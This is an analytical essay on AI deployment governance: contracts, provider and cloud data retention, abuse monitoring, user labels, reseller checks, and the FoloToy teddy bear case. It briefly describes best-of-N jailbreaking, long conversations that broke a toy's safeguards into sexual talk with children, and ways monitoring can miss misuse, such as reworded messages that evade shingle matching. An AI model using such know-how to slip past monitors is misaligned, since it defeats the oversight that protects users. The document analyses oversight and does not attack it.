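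Anthropic's indemnity does not cover copyright claims to the extent that they arise from combining Claude's output with other companies' technology, or from data that the customer supplied. The shop's chatbot combines Claude with a product catalog and order records, so lawyers could argue over how much protection is left. OpenAI withdraws its copyright indemnity from API customers who disabled or ignored its safety features, which gives a software firm a financial reason to keep using them. A similar condition might do more for safety if it applied to other harms, but OpenAI would first have to indemnify customers against those harms.

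Both companies also cap their ordinary liability to a customer at roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If the software firm pays $2,000 a month for the model, it can usually recover no more than $24,000, even if a fault in the model has cost it $500,000 in claims from shops. The caps do not apply to the indemnities, so the firm's promise to cover the provider has no limit. OpenAI also lifted its cap for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct.

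If the software firm is judgment-proof, as in Shavell's example, its indemnity is worth no more than its assets, so these clauses protect a provider less than their wording implies. They can still weaken the provider's incentive to take care when the customer is a large corporation that can pay. If the firm and the provider disagree about who caused a loss, the terms require arbitration, which is usually private, so other firms learn little from the outcome.

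A contract between two companies divides costs between them, but it cannot normally take away the rights of someone who never signed it, so none of this settles what the courier can claim.

### What the terms do not ask for

Suppose the software firm discovers that its chatbot has been calling a recalled battery safe. Anthropic requires customers to report promptly if someone breaks into their account or attacks it, but it doesn't require them to report that a product has given dangerous answers. The usage policy provides an address where anyone can notify Anthropic of an answer they think is inaccurate or harmful. Because this is voluntary, a firm that fears losing its account or its reputation may choose not to report the problem.

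Developers' warnings to their customers are also patchy. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI agreed to notify customers if an update materially reduced what the service could do. An update that made a model slightly more confident about batteries would probably not count, because the model would still do everything it did before. The software firm would have to find the change through its own tests, and the terms do not require it to run any after an update.

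The terms also set no acceptable error rate. Anthropic provides its service "as is" and disclaims any promise that the answers are accurate. OpenAI promised that its service would broadly match its documentation, but not that content would be correct. A provider could hardly promise a single accuracy figure for every question people might ask, whereas CBP's software only matched faces. The software firm knows what questions its chatbot will get and could promise the shop an accuracy figure for those, but it would then take on a risk that its supplier has refused.

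Providers require human review where the stakes are high. OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes actions in areas such as employment, housing, credit and medicine without human review. Anthropic is more specific about the reviewer, who must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, a license where the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. Some wholly favorable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim in full, may go ahead without review, but a partial payment may not.

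Anthropic also makes the reviewer responsible for whether the advice or decision is accurate and appropriate. This assigns the duty to a specific person, which many contracts fail to do. But the reviewer could also be blamed for a fault deep in the system, the problem that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes. Neither company's policy requires customers to record how long a review took or how often the reviewer disagreed with the model. Without such records, it would be difficult to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves 200 outputs an hour.

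### When the customer is a government

Governments can sometimes negotiate terms that ordinary businesses cannot. Anthropic's usage policy bans, among other things, using Claude for battlefield management, weapons targeting or tracking people without their consent. But the company may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the contract's limits and safeguards to be adequate. Under OpenAI's rules, the company must review and approve national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and any exception it grants covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. It also requires human judgment in high-stakes decisions such as the use of force.

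How an agency buys a model affects whether it accepts these restrictions itself. US agencies can order Claude from Carahsoft, a reseller, under the General Services Administration's catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. Carahsoft takes the order, but the version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for these orders is an agreement between Anthropic and the agency. The OpenAI terms that Carahsoft offers agencies also make the agency OpenAI's customer. In both cases, the provider and the agency can argue about a clause they have both accepted.

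An agency that uses a model inside a contractor's software may have no such agreement. Anthropic's policy covers the end users of products that integrate Claude, which on its face includes the agency's analysts, but the contractor accepted the terms. The policy allows Anthropic to tailor restrictions in contracts with government customers, but it does not specify what happens when the customer is a private contractor serving several agencies with different legal powers. OpenAI's wording is clearer about exceptions, because permission for one partner and use would not extend to the contractor's next client.

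In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department openly disputed which uses were permitted, including uses that reached the department through the contractor Palantir. The published terms show why such a dispute is hard to settle by reading contracts. An agency can truthfully object that it never agreed to the provider's rules, and the provider can reply that the contractor had no right to offer a use that those rules prohibit. The contractor may have promised the agency a working product and promised the provider that it would restrict how the agency uses it. If the two promises conflict, the contractor has to break or renegotiate one.

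The provider and the government agency each have a reasonable case for deciding how a model may be used. The provider has tested the model and may know that it is too unreliable for choosing targets. The provider also has no duty to sell its work for every lawful purpose. The agency answers to courts and elected officials, and it has good reason not to let a supplier interrupt lawful operations or set public policy through a usage policy that can change at short notice. The provider's claim seems strongest for limits based on what the model can do safely. It is weaker where the model works well enough and the two disagree about which lawful uses are right, though the provider can still refuse to sell.

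In practice, the outcome may depend on who can stop the service. A provider that runs the model on its own computers can suspend the contractor, even if the provider has no contract with the agency. When a cloud platform hosts the model, enforcement may depend on the platform's cooperation and on how much the provider can see. The agency can threaten to take its business elsewhere, a threat that matters more to a contractor with few other clients than to a provider with thousands.

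Public buyers also try to pass duties up the supply chain. The White House budget office issued rules on buying AI in 2025, and the General Services Administration proposed an AI clause for its contracts in 2026. But the company that signs such a clause may not control the model. Suppose an agency requires a contractor to report every serious model fault within three days and to pay up to $5 million for a breach. If the contractor rents the model on standard terms for $100,000 a year, it has no assurance that the provider will tell it about faults, and it can usually recover no more than $100,000 if the provider causes the breach.

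The contractor could raise its price to cover the risk, look for a provider that offers better terms, or sign and hope it can comply. A large agency might get providers to change their standard terms, because its contractors would all ask for the same thing. A small agency has less influence, and its clause may commit the contractor to something that nobody in the chain can deliver.

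## What each party can see of how a model is used

A model provider can enforce its usage rules only against uses it knows about. Any company that runs a language model must process each request as readable text, because in practice a model cannot answer an encrypted question. Whether to store that text or let employees read it is a separate decision, and which company makes it depends on the model and the route the request takes.

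### Straight to the model provider

Suppose the software firm behind the bicycle shop's chatbot rents a model directly from OpenAI. A shopper asks whether she can leave her battery charging overnight. The firm's server adds the chatbot's standing instructions and a page from the shop's catalog to her question, then sends everything to OpenAI. OpenAI's computers process all of it, but the request doesn't show where she keeps the bicycle or what she does after reading the answer.

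OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs can include prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, which sort text into categories such as harmless and suspicious. Customers can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their requests and responses after processing. If the software firm gets it, OpenAI has no stored conversations with which to check whether the firm is enforcing the rules on its users, as its contract requires.

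Zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI still scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review. Some features, such as saved conversations, cannot work without storage. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model after written notice. It then stores the customer's text in encrypted form, which its reviewers normally cannot read. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it instead lets reviewers read the text its classifiers flag.

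Anthropic has a stricter rule for its strongest models, whose prompts and answers must be stored for at least 30 days on every platform. *Covered Models* lists three versions each of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, the latest from November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff cannot read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in limited cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Eligible customers can still have zero retention with Anthropic's other models.

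### Through a cloud platform

Some cloud platforms keep a model's traffic within their own systems, while others handle the sale and leave the model's developer to run it.

On Amazon Bedrock, the traffic stays with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that lets customers choose how much storage to accept. A customer that chooses none can use Claude Opus 4.8, and neither AWS nor Anthropic stores its text. If the same customer tries Claude Fable 5.2, Bedrock blocks the request until it agrees to storage and review. AWS then keeps all the text for up to 30 days and may have people review it, but does not share it with Anthropic. For most OpenAI models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier flags.

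Fable customers on Bedrock initially had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (June 2026). With every earlier model on Bedrock, this data had stayed inside AWS. AWS has since taken over the review, which customers probably prefer, but Anthropic no longer sees this traffic. AWS does not state in either document whether it tells Anthropic when it catches someone misusing Claude.

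Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes several tiers of monitoring. For most of its own models, Google may store prompts for up to 90 days if a classifier finds something suspicious. Customers with a separate master agreement are exempt by default. If those customers are mainly large companies, Google monitors a small software firm more closely than a corporation that sends far more requests.

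Google keeps logs of everything for up to 30 days when a customer uses what it calls "Advanced AI", a group that includes all versions of Claude Fable and of OpenAI's GPT Astra. Both Google and the model providers run automated tools on these logs, and Google employees may read flagged prompts. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* also has an unusually strong flow-down clause, which requires a reseller to put equivalent terms in its customers' contracts and give Google the right to enforce them. Google could therefore hold a software firm to these terms even if the firm bought everything from a reseller.

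It is unclear whether Google passes text from Fable 5 to Anthropic. Google Cloud tells Fable 5 customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic, but Anthropic says retained data stays in Google's cloud. Perhaps Anthropic's tools examine the logs there, or one of the pages is out of date, as AWS's old rule now is. A software firm that has to tell the shops it serves where their customers' words go would need to ask whether Anthropic receives them.

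Microsoft's AI model platform, Microsoft Foundry, treats OpenAI's models and Claude differently. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself and does not make prompts available to OpenAI. Microsoft filters text as the model processes it and looks for signs of repeated abuse. If it finds any, AI models usually review a sample first, and Microsoft employees may then read flagged material. Microsoft stores text for up to 30 days, according to an answer on its help forum, Microsoft Q&A (2025). Approved customers can have storage and human review turned off, although Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human reviewers.

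Anthropic, by contrast, operates Claude itself even when the customer buys it from Microsoft. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Microsoft's computers, but Fable runs on Anthropic's. In both cases, Anthropic reviews the content its safety systems flag.

| Route | Text kept by default | Who may review it | Does the model provider get the text? |
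|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API | Abuse logs, up to 30 days | OpenAI | Yes |
| Anthropic's own API, Claude Fable 5.2 | Everything, at least 30 days | Anthropic | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5.2 | Everything, up to 30 days | AWS | No |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody | No |
| Amazon Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS's automated systems | No |
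| Google Cloud, Claude Fable 5 | Everything, up to 30 days | Google | The two companies' pages conflict |
| Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI models | Samples of suspicious traffic, up to 30 days | Microsoft | No |
| Microsoft Foundry, Claude Fable 5.2 | Everything, at least 30 days | Anthropic | Yes |

Eligible companies can temporarily avoid the 30-day rule for Fable because Anthropic is offering them zero retention for "their own internal business applications". AWS gives December 31, 2026 as the end date on Bedrock. A bank whose analysts use Claude might qualify, but a software firm that sells chatbots to shops probably would not, because its application isn't internal.

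A customer can also lose zero retention by accident. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists features that store data regardless of the customer's other settings. If a developer connects a model to Google Search, Google keeps the resulting queries for up to three days, though without linking them to the customer. If the developer connects it to Google Maps, Google keeps prompts and answers for 30 days. A developer who added a map of repair shops to the chatbot could break a promise the firm's lawyers had made.

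### Inside an integrator's product

The shopper types into the software firm's product, so the firm can record the whole conversation, the order she asked about and any refund the chatbot issued. The model provider or cloud platform gets only what the firm chooses to include in each request. The shop depends on what the firm shows it, which might be just a weekly count of conversations.

The firm also has its own storage policy. It may tell the shop that the chatbot runs with "zero data retention" when the phrase covers only its arrangement with the model provider, and the firm itself keeps every conversation for years. The shop might then assume that nobody keeps the conversations.

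A business that buys AI inside a larger product may depend on the integrator for choices about data retention. Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude offer zero retention to their own eligible business customers, on terms it agrees with the product's maker. Microsoft makes some Anthropic models available in its online services on the condition that Anthropic stores customer data. The customer has to enable these models separately, but an employee who uses one to summarize a contract may never learn that Anthropic now has a copy.

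### Text without a purpose, and a purpose without the wider pattern

Suppose someone asks a model to write a message telling a shop's customer that her payment has failed and she must enter her card details again. The request may come from the shop, which may have a good reason to send the message, or from a thief imitating the shop. The model provider sees the same words in both cases, but the shop can quickly check its records to see whether the payment failed.

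If 300 accounts request nearly the same message on the same day, each with a different shop's name, the provider could notice this quickly and would have good reason to suspect fraud. Each real shop would see only its own traffic, which might look normal.

The provider sees far more requests than any one deployer but knows much less about each. A cloud platform sees traffic to models from several providers, which no single provider does, but it usually knows no more about a request's purpose than the model's provider does.

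Anthropic requires traffic to its strongest models to be stored because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of steps that look harmless individually. But when AWS stores the Bedrock traffic, Google stores its own and Anthropic stores the rest, each company has only part of the record of an attacker who uses all three routes.

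### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Outsiders exposed how Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft acted only afterward. The case is mainly about data storage, not a language model, but Microsoft's position was much like that of a cloud platform that distributes AI.

In August 2025, Davies and Abraham (2025) reported for the Guardian, in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, that the unit stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls each day on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They wrote that the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for giving the unit a customized, segregated area of Azure. The reporters worked with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call and, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource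 Centre, had leaked documents.

Microsoft (2025) responded that its standard terms prohibit this type of use, and on August 15 it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a formal review. According to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the investigation relied on company records, financial statements, contracts and internal correspondence, and did not examine the unit's data directly. From these records, Microsoft could establish how much storage Israel's defense ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services, but not whose voices were in the files.

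They were still enough for Microsoft to act. On September 25, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services", including cloud storage and AI, for a unit of the ministry. Smith had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, and the review was still under way.

Microsoft had a rule against this use and could switch the services off. Its commitment not to access customers' data limited what it could learn about the purpose. But the reporters' account suggests that Microsoft knew it was hosting an intelligence agency in a specially built area, which gave it reason to ask detailed questions at the start. A cloud provider can ask customers what they plan to store, and require outside checks of their answers, without opening any files.

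Microsoft's decision may also have had a limited effect. According to Guardian reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. A distributor that stops serving a customer cannot prevent a rival from taking over. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has since complained to the data protection regulator in Ireland, where Microsoft has its European headquarters, alleging that the processing of this data "facilitated war crimes".

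### Why most flags are false

Journalists found Unit 8200's files by talking to people and reading documents. Model providers hope to detect most misuse with software that checks traffic, but when harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate check mostly raises false alarms.

Suppose 100 of 10 million requests are harmful. A classifier catches 99 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

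| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | about 10,100 |

Only 99 of the roughly 10,100 flagged requests, about 1 percent, are harmful. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of about 100 without missing any more harmful requests.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common violations are. If 1 percent of requests broke a rule, about 91 percent of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Automated checks can therefore work well for common violations, such as spam, and badly for the rare, serious ones that worry providers most.

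At two minutes per flag, one person would need about 337 hours, or 42 eight-hour days, to review all the flags. Only about one in a hundred would be a harmful request, so the reviewer might well start to dismiss flags out of habit. Suspending an account after a single flag would be worse, because about 99 of every 100 suspensions would be mistaken.

A second automated check can reduce the number of flags a reviewer has to read. If it kept 95 percent of the harmful requests and 2 percent of the harmless ones, the reviewer would receive about 294 flags, of which 94 would be harmful. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because different classifiers often flag the same harmless requests. Both might flag a nurse's question about overdoses, for example.

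Counting flags by account may help more. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts, and five of these accounts sent 20 harmful requests each. False alarms average one for every ten accounts, while each of the five has about 20 flags. The provider could find those five by storing only flags and account numbers, not conversations. But false alarms aren't spread evenly, and a company that tests other firms' security would trigger many of them.

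Intermediaries make this kind of counting harder. If a software firm sends a million harmless requests for hundreds of shops through one account, the account will trigger about 1,000 false alarms. One abusive user who triggers 20 more alarms will not stand out unless the firm attaches a safety identifier, a coded label for each end user.

Reviewers also lack the information to settle many cases, so they may have to ask the customer. Google may contact the customer directly. AWS sends its questions to the email address on the account and can suspend a customer that does not reply. In the bicycle shop's chain, that email goes to the software firm, which might have to ask the shop what it remembers about the shopper. If the firm no longer reads that inbox, every shop it serves could lose its chatbot because of one false alarm.

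### The case for confidentiality

If a provider's staff read all 10,100 flagged requests, they would go through about 10,000 harmless ones to find 99 harmful ones. Some of the harmless requests would contain medical questions, business plans or details of a divorce, and most of the people who sent them would have done nothing to justify a stranger reading their words.

For some professions, privacy is also a legal duty. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports feedback from more than 100 customers, including banks, hospitals and law firms. Many work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, confidential financial information or drug-safety reports. They wanted any reviewing done by their own staff, who already had the right training and clearance. If another company held their data, they would also have to notify their own customers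 and update contracts.

Stored conversations can be stolen, and the breach at Perceptics showed that a supplier can lose data its customer did not know it had. Limiting storage to 30 days reduces this risk, but only storing nothing removes it.

A company selling AI has commercial reasons to favor the position its customers prefer, and so do the customers Anthropic quotes in its announcement. The argument still seems right for a hospital or law firm with a competent security team, but it is much weaker for an unvetted new customer that wants a powerful model with no records. Requiring customers to apply for zero retention, as OpenAI does, is a sensible way to tell these customers apart if the provider examines each applicant's own monitoring as well as its budget.

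### Finding patterns without reading conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to detect patterns across requests without letting their staff read the text. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's version with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Anthropic then announced a similar system.

OpenAI calls its system Private Safety Processing. As OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it, the process has four steps:

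1. The customer's text stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that the customer holds.
2. Automated systems examine related requests together and look for signs of misuse.
3. If they find some, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, but its staff cannot see the text. The customer gets the full alert.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act. A customer that disagrees can choose to share the relevant text and appeal.

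Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards let customers keep their data in their own cloud account. Automated systems analyze a moving window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's login details. Alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available by late fall 2026.

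Neither company gave detection or false-alarm rates in its announcement. If OpenAI's system were as accurate as the classifier in the example, OpenAI would receive about 10,100 alerts and have no text to help it identify the 99 that matter. It could count the alerts, rank them by severity and ask customers to explain them, but a dishonest customer could lie.

Alerting the customer works best when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if a criminal is using its account or an employee is misusing the model, and it can check much faster than Anthropic could. An integrator may be less eager to investigate a client that pays it $50,000 a year. If the customer itself is misusing the model, the alert mainly warns it to be more careful. Anthropic would still have some oversight of that customer because it runs its real-time classifiers on all traffic.

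Comparing customers may also be harder when each holds its own data and keys. The 300 requests for fake payment messages were suspicious only because the provider could see them together. Neither company explains in its announcement how its system would connect text held by separate customers.

One possible answer is to compare coded fragments of the text. For a version of its Gemini 4 model with looser limits on cybersecurity work, Google Cloud keeps logs inside the customer's environment and may turn them into "anonymized shingles" to analyze patterns of use. Shingles are usually short, overlapping runs of words. For example, "Your payment has failed" would give "your payment has" and "payment has failed". A computer can convert each run into a code, and two messages that share most of their codes are probably near copies. This could catch an attacker who changes a few words at a time,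 but a completely rewritten message would have few matching codes. The codes are also not perfectly private, because anyone who knows the conversion method can guess a phrase and check whether its code appears.

Providers can also have a model summarize each conversation, group similar summaries and show analysts only the groups above a minimum size. An analyst might learn that 2 percent of conversations in cycling products concern battery charging, without seeing any of them. The provider might then test its model's battery advice, which no individual shop has enough traffic to do well. But the minimum size that protects individuals also hides rare misuse. If a group must include at least 1,000 accounts, the five abusive accounts in the example will never appear in a report.

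## Tracing misuse to a user and acting on it

A model provider that spots a suspicious pattern in its traffic still has to work out who is behind it. If the requests come from the bicycle shop's chatbot, suspending the software firm's account would stop the misuse but also shut down the chatbot for its other users.

### A label for each end user

OpenAI lets developers send a safety identifier with each request, a coded label that stands for one end user. Suppose a shopper logs in to the shop's site and asks about her battery. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices* and OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the process works like this:

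1. The software firm hashes her username or email address, which means running it through a formula that turns any text into a code. The same address always gives the same code, and nobody can practically run the formula backwards.
2. The firm sends the code with her question, and again whenever she returns. OpenAI can then tell that 40 requests came from one person without learning her name.
3. OpenAI's classifiers sort the requests by risk.
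4. If she may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can hold back an answer while it runs more checks. She gets the answer late if it passes and not at all if it fails.
5. If OpenAI is highly confident that she broke the rules, it blocks her label, and all her later requests fail. Other shoppers notice nothing.

The firm knows which username belongs to which code, so it can look up the person OpenAI has blocked. The code doesn't fully hide her identity, because anyone who guesses her email address can hash it and compare the result with the code. The firm can prevent this by mixing a secret into the address before hashing it.

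If the firm sends no labels, OpenAI can act only on the firm as a whole. When a firm repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI stops the firm's access to GPT-5.

Suspected hacking can bring a faster response. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity risk. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off an entire organization that doesn't send labels. If the organization sends labels, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. If one person's activity led to a seven-day suspension of a software firm whose chatbots serve 60,000 shoppers a month, about 14,000 shoppers would be affected.

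OpenAI recommends labels but does not require them. The threat of suspension gives the software firm some reason to add them, but a firm that has never received a warning may not bother. A requirement would make more sense if it covered only products that the public can talk to, since some programs, such as one that translates a catalog overnight, have no individual users.

Other providers offer similar tools. Anthropic's API has an optional field for a coded user label, which Anthropic may use to detect abuse. Microsoft lets developers attach details about the end user to requests so that the customer's own security staff can see them in alerts. This suits a company monitoring its employees, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's labels are more useful when the provider has to act.

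### Where labels fall short

Many shoppers never log in. OpenAI suggests labeling them by session, but a block on a session lasts only until the person's next visit. Even for registered users, OpenAI warns that a block works only if the developer stops people from opening new accounts. A shop that accepts any email address can do little to prevent that, and requiring proof of identity to answer a product question would be unreasonable.

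A label also identifies a user only within the product that created it. Someone blocked from the shop's chatbot can move to another company's product, which will probably assign them a different label. OpenAI cannot confirm that each label stands for one real person, so it relies on the developer to assign labels honestly.

The software firm also has to decide whom to label. It might find it simpler to give each shop one label, because it knows the shops but not their customers. OpenAI could then block a shop's chatbot because of one abusive shopper. The block would be hard to undo, because OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". The firm could give the shop a new label, but that looks much like the evasion the block is supposed to prevent.

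### Checks before access

Labels help an honest developer separate one bad user from the rest. They do not help when the developer misuses the model, so providers also check some customers before giving them access.

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced organization verification for developers who want access to certain models. Someone from the organization shows a government ID, and each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. This makes it harder for a suspended developer to return under another name, but it doesn't reveal what the developer is building.

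Trusted-access programs give approved customers capabilities that the provider restricts for everyone else. OpenAI's program for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which require separate approvals. An approval for Daybreak Blue covers only a particular person or service, project and model. For its most capable security model, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires customers to list the internet addresses that will send requests, which should make it harder to lend access to someone else.

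Some proposals would legally require such checks. Know-your-customer rules already require banks to establish who their customers are and what they use their accounts for. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for cloud computing that would require American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal concerned rented computers more than access to finished models, but the same approach could apply to an API.

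OpenAI encourages developers to know their customers by making users register and log in, and notes that asking for a credit card or ID reduces risk further. How much checking a product needs depends on what it can do. A chatbot that only picks answers from a shop's help pages needs very little, while one that writes and runs any program a stranger asks for needs more.

### Customers the provider never meets

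A reseller's account may carry requests from hundreds of software firms, each with thousands of end users, and the model provider may know none of them. Banks have faced a similar problem for much longer in correspondent banking. A small bank in Honduras that wants to send dollars abroad typically holds an account with a large bank in New York, which then makes payments for people it has never met. If a third bank sends its own customers' payments through the Honduran bank's account, an arrangement called nesting, the New York bank is another step removed from the person paying.

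Under international standards, the New York bank must examine the Honduran bank itself, including its owners, its business and how well it checks its customers, but it need not investigate each of those customers. International transfers generally carry the names of the sender and recipient, so the New York bank can compare those names with sanctions lists and ask about any payment that looks odd.

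A model provider could treat resellers much the same way. It could review a reseller's checks before approving the reseller, require a separate label for each of the reseller's customers, and reserve the right to ask which customer a label refers to. OpenAI's approval requirement for distributors and Google's flow-down clause for resellers already provide part of such a system.

Banking also shows how badly this can work. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion to settle US charges over money laundering. Its American bank had put Mexico in its lowest risk category and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the American bank. HSBC Mexico was the American bank's sister company, and HSBC could have inspected its controls far more easily than a model provider could inspect an independent reseller's.

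Strict enforcement also has a drawback. Rather than risk fines, many large banks dropped foreign banks that brought in little business, and the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. If a model provider were liable for everything a reseller's customers did, it might also drop small resellers, and software firms in poorer countries could lose access without having done anything wrong.

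The analogy is weaker in other respects. A bank transfer has a sender, a recipient and an amount, while a request to a model often reveals no purpose. Banks also need licenses and have supervisors. An AI reseller usually has neither, so the provider has to rely on what the reseller tells it and whatever it can check itself.

Unofficial resellers make no promises to the provider. They obtain accounts under false pretenses and resell access, often to people in countries the provider does not serve. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers. Some of this access came through commercial resale services. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and also carried ordinary customers' requests. Closing those accounts would have cut off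 people who may have thought they were buying a normal service.

Buyers may also not get the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used for 187 academic papers. It tested three of them and often found signs that they were not using the model they advertised. If a software firm bought cheap access from such a service and its chatbot gave dangerous battery advice, the firm could not be sure which company's model had produced the advice.

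### The talking teddy bear

FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that talked with children. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could switch to another company's model on a website. FoloToy was the integrator, and the child was the end user.

In 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought Kumma and three other AI toys. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) report testing three of the four, because the other could not stay connected to the internet. They asked the toys about dangerous household objects, drugs, sex and religion, both in brief exchanges and in conversations of up to an hour.

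In brief exchanges, Kumma tended to give a little information and then change the subject. When asked where to find knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and added that a child should ask an adult for help. In longer conversations, its safeguards failed. After a researcher mentioned "kink", the bear described several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In another conversation, a researcher asked more persistently about several sexual topics, and the bear itself introduced role-play between teachers and students and between parents and children. The other two toys did better, though one said where to find matches.

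All of the sexual conversations took place on GPT-4o. Kumma also gave instructions for lighting a match, but Murray and colleagues got these after switching the bear to a model from the French company Mistral. Some news coverage blurred this difference. *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (Veltman, 2025) mentioned the match advice as background to OpenAI's response. A parent who heard such advice would be even less likely to know which company's model it came from.

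PIRG published its findings on November 13, 2025. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* that OpenAI told the group within days that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and promised a safety audit of the whole range.

Kumma was back on sale before the end of the month. FoloToy said it had spent a "full week" reviewing, testing and strengthening its safeguards. R.J. Cross, one of the PIRG researchers, told Landymore that a week seemed short, but that it mattered more whether the toys now behaved better.

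It was unclear which model the bear was using. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found that owners could choose OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 models and concluded that the suspension seemed to be over. A few days later, the news agency AFP reported in Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale after explicit chatbot* (2025) that FoloToy's website named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

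Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 in 2026, although OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. FoloToy may have advertised a model it did not have, opened an account under another name, or bought access through a distributor whose traffic OpenAI does not see. FoloToy therefore lost a supplier through the suspension, at least officially, and could replace it with a competitor within weeks.

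Even so, the Kumma bear did better when PIRG tested AI toys again in November 2026. It cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). A better model, stricter filters or both could explain the change. A plastic bunny from another company, Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, although Alilo had promised a detailed review after the first test.

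### Why PIRG found the problem first

OpenAI had told PIRG that it monitored its services for violations, but it publicly acted against FoloToy only after PIRG's report. PIRG knew that it was talking to a teddy bear. To OpenAI, the same conversation could have looked like an adult asking about sex, which may well be allowed. But FoloToy's standing instructions to the model probably mentioned a toy or a child, and OpenAI could have searched for such words.

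There may also have been little for OpenAI to notice. Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to bring up kink or ask the more persistent questions that they asked. Monitoring can find a failure only in conversations that have already happened, so testing is needed to catch one before a child runs into it. OpenAI's current blocks on individual labels also focus on suspicious biology and chemistry, so a teddy bear's conversations may not have been a priority.

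PIRG's four toys cost $494 at list prices, so any model provider could afford to test the children's products that use its models. It would first need to know which products those were. Cross told Landymore that if she ran an AI company, she would at least want a list of the developers making products for children.

OpenAI might not have been able to compile a complete list from its own records. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative told the technology site Ars Technica that the company had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain (*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). OpenAI was investigating whether Alilo used its API. If another software firm supplied the bunny's chatbot, Alilo would be beyond OpenAI's accountability horizon.

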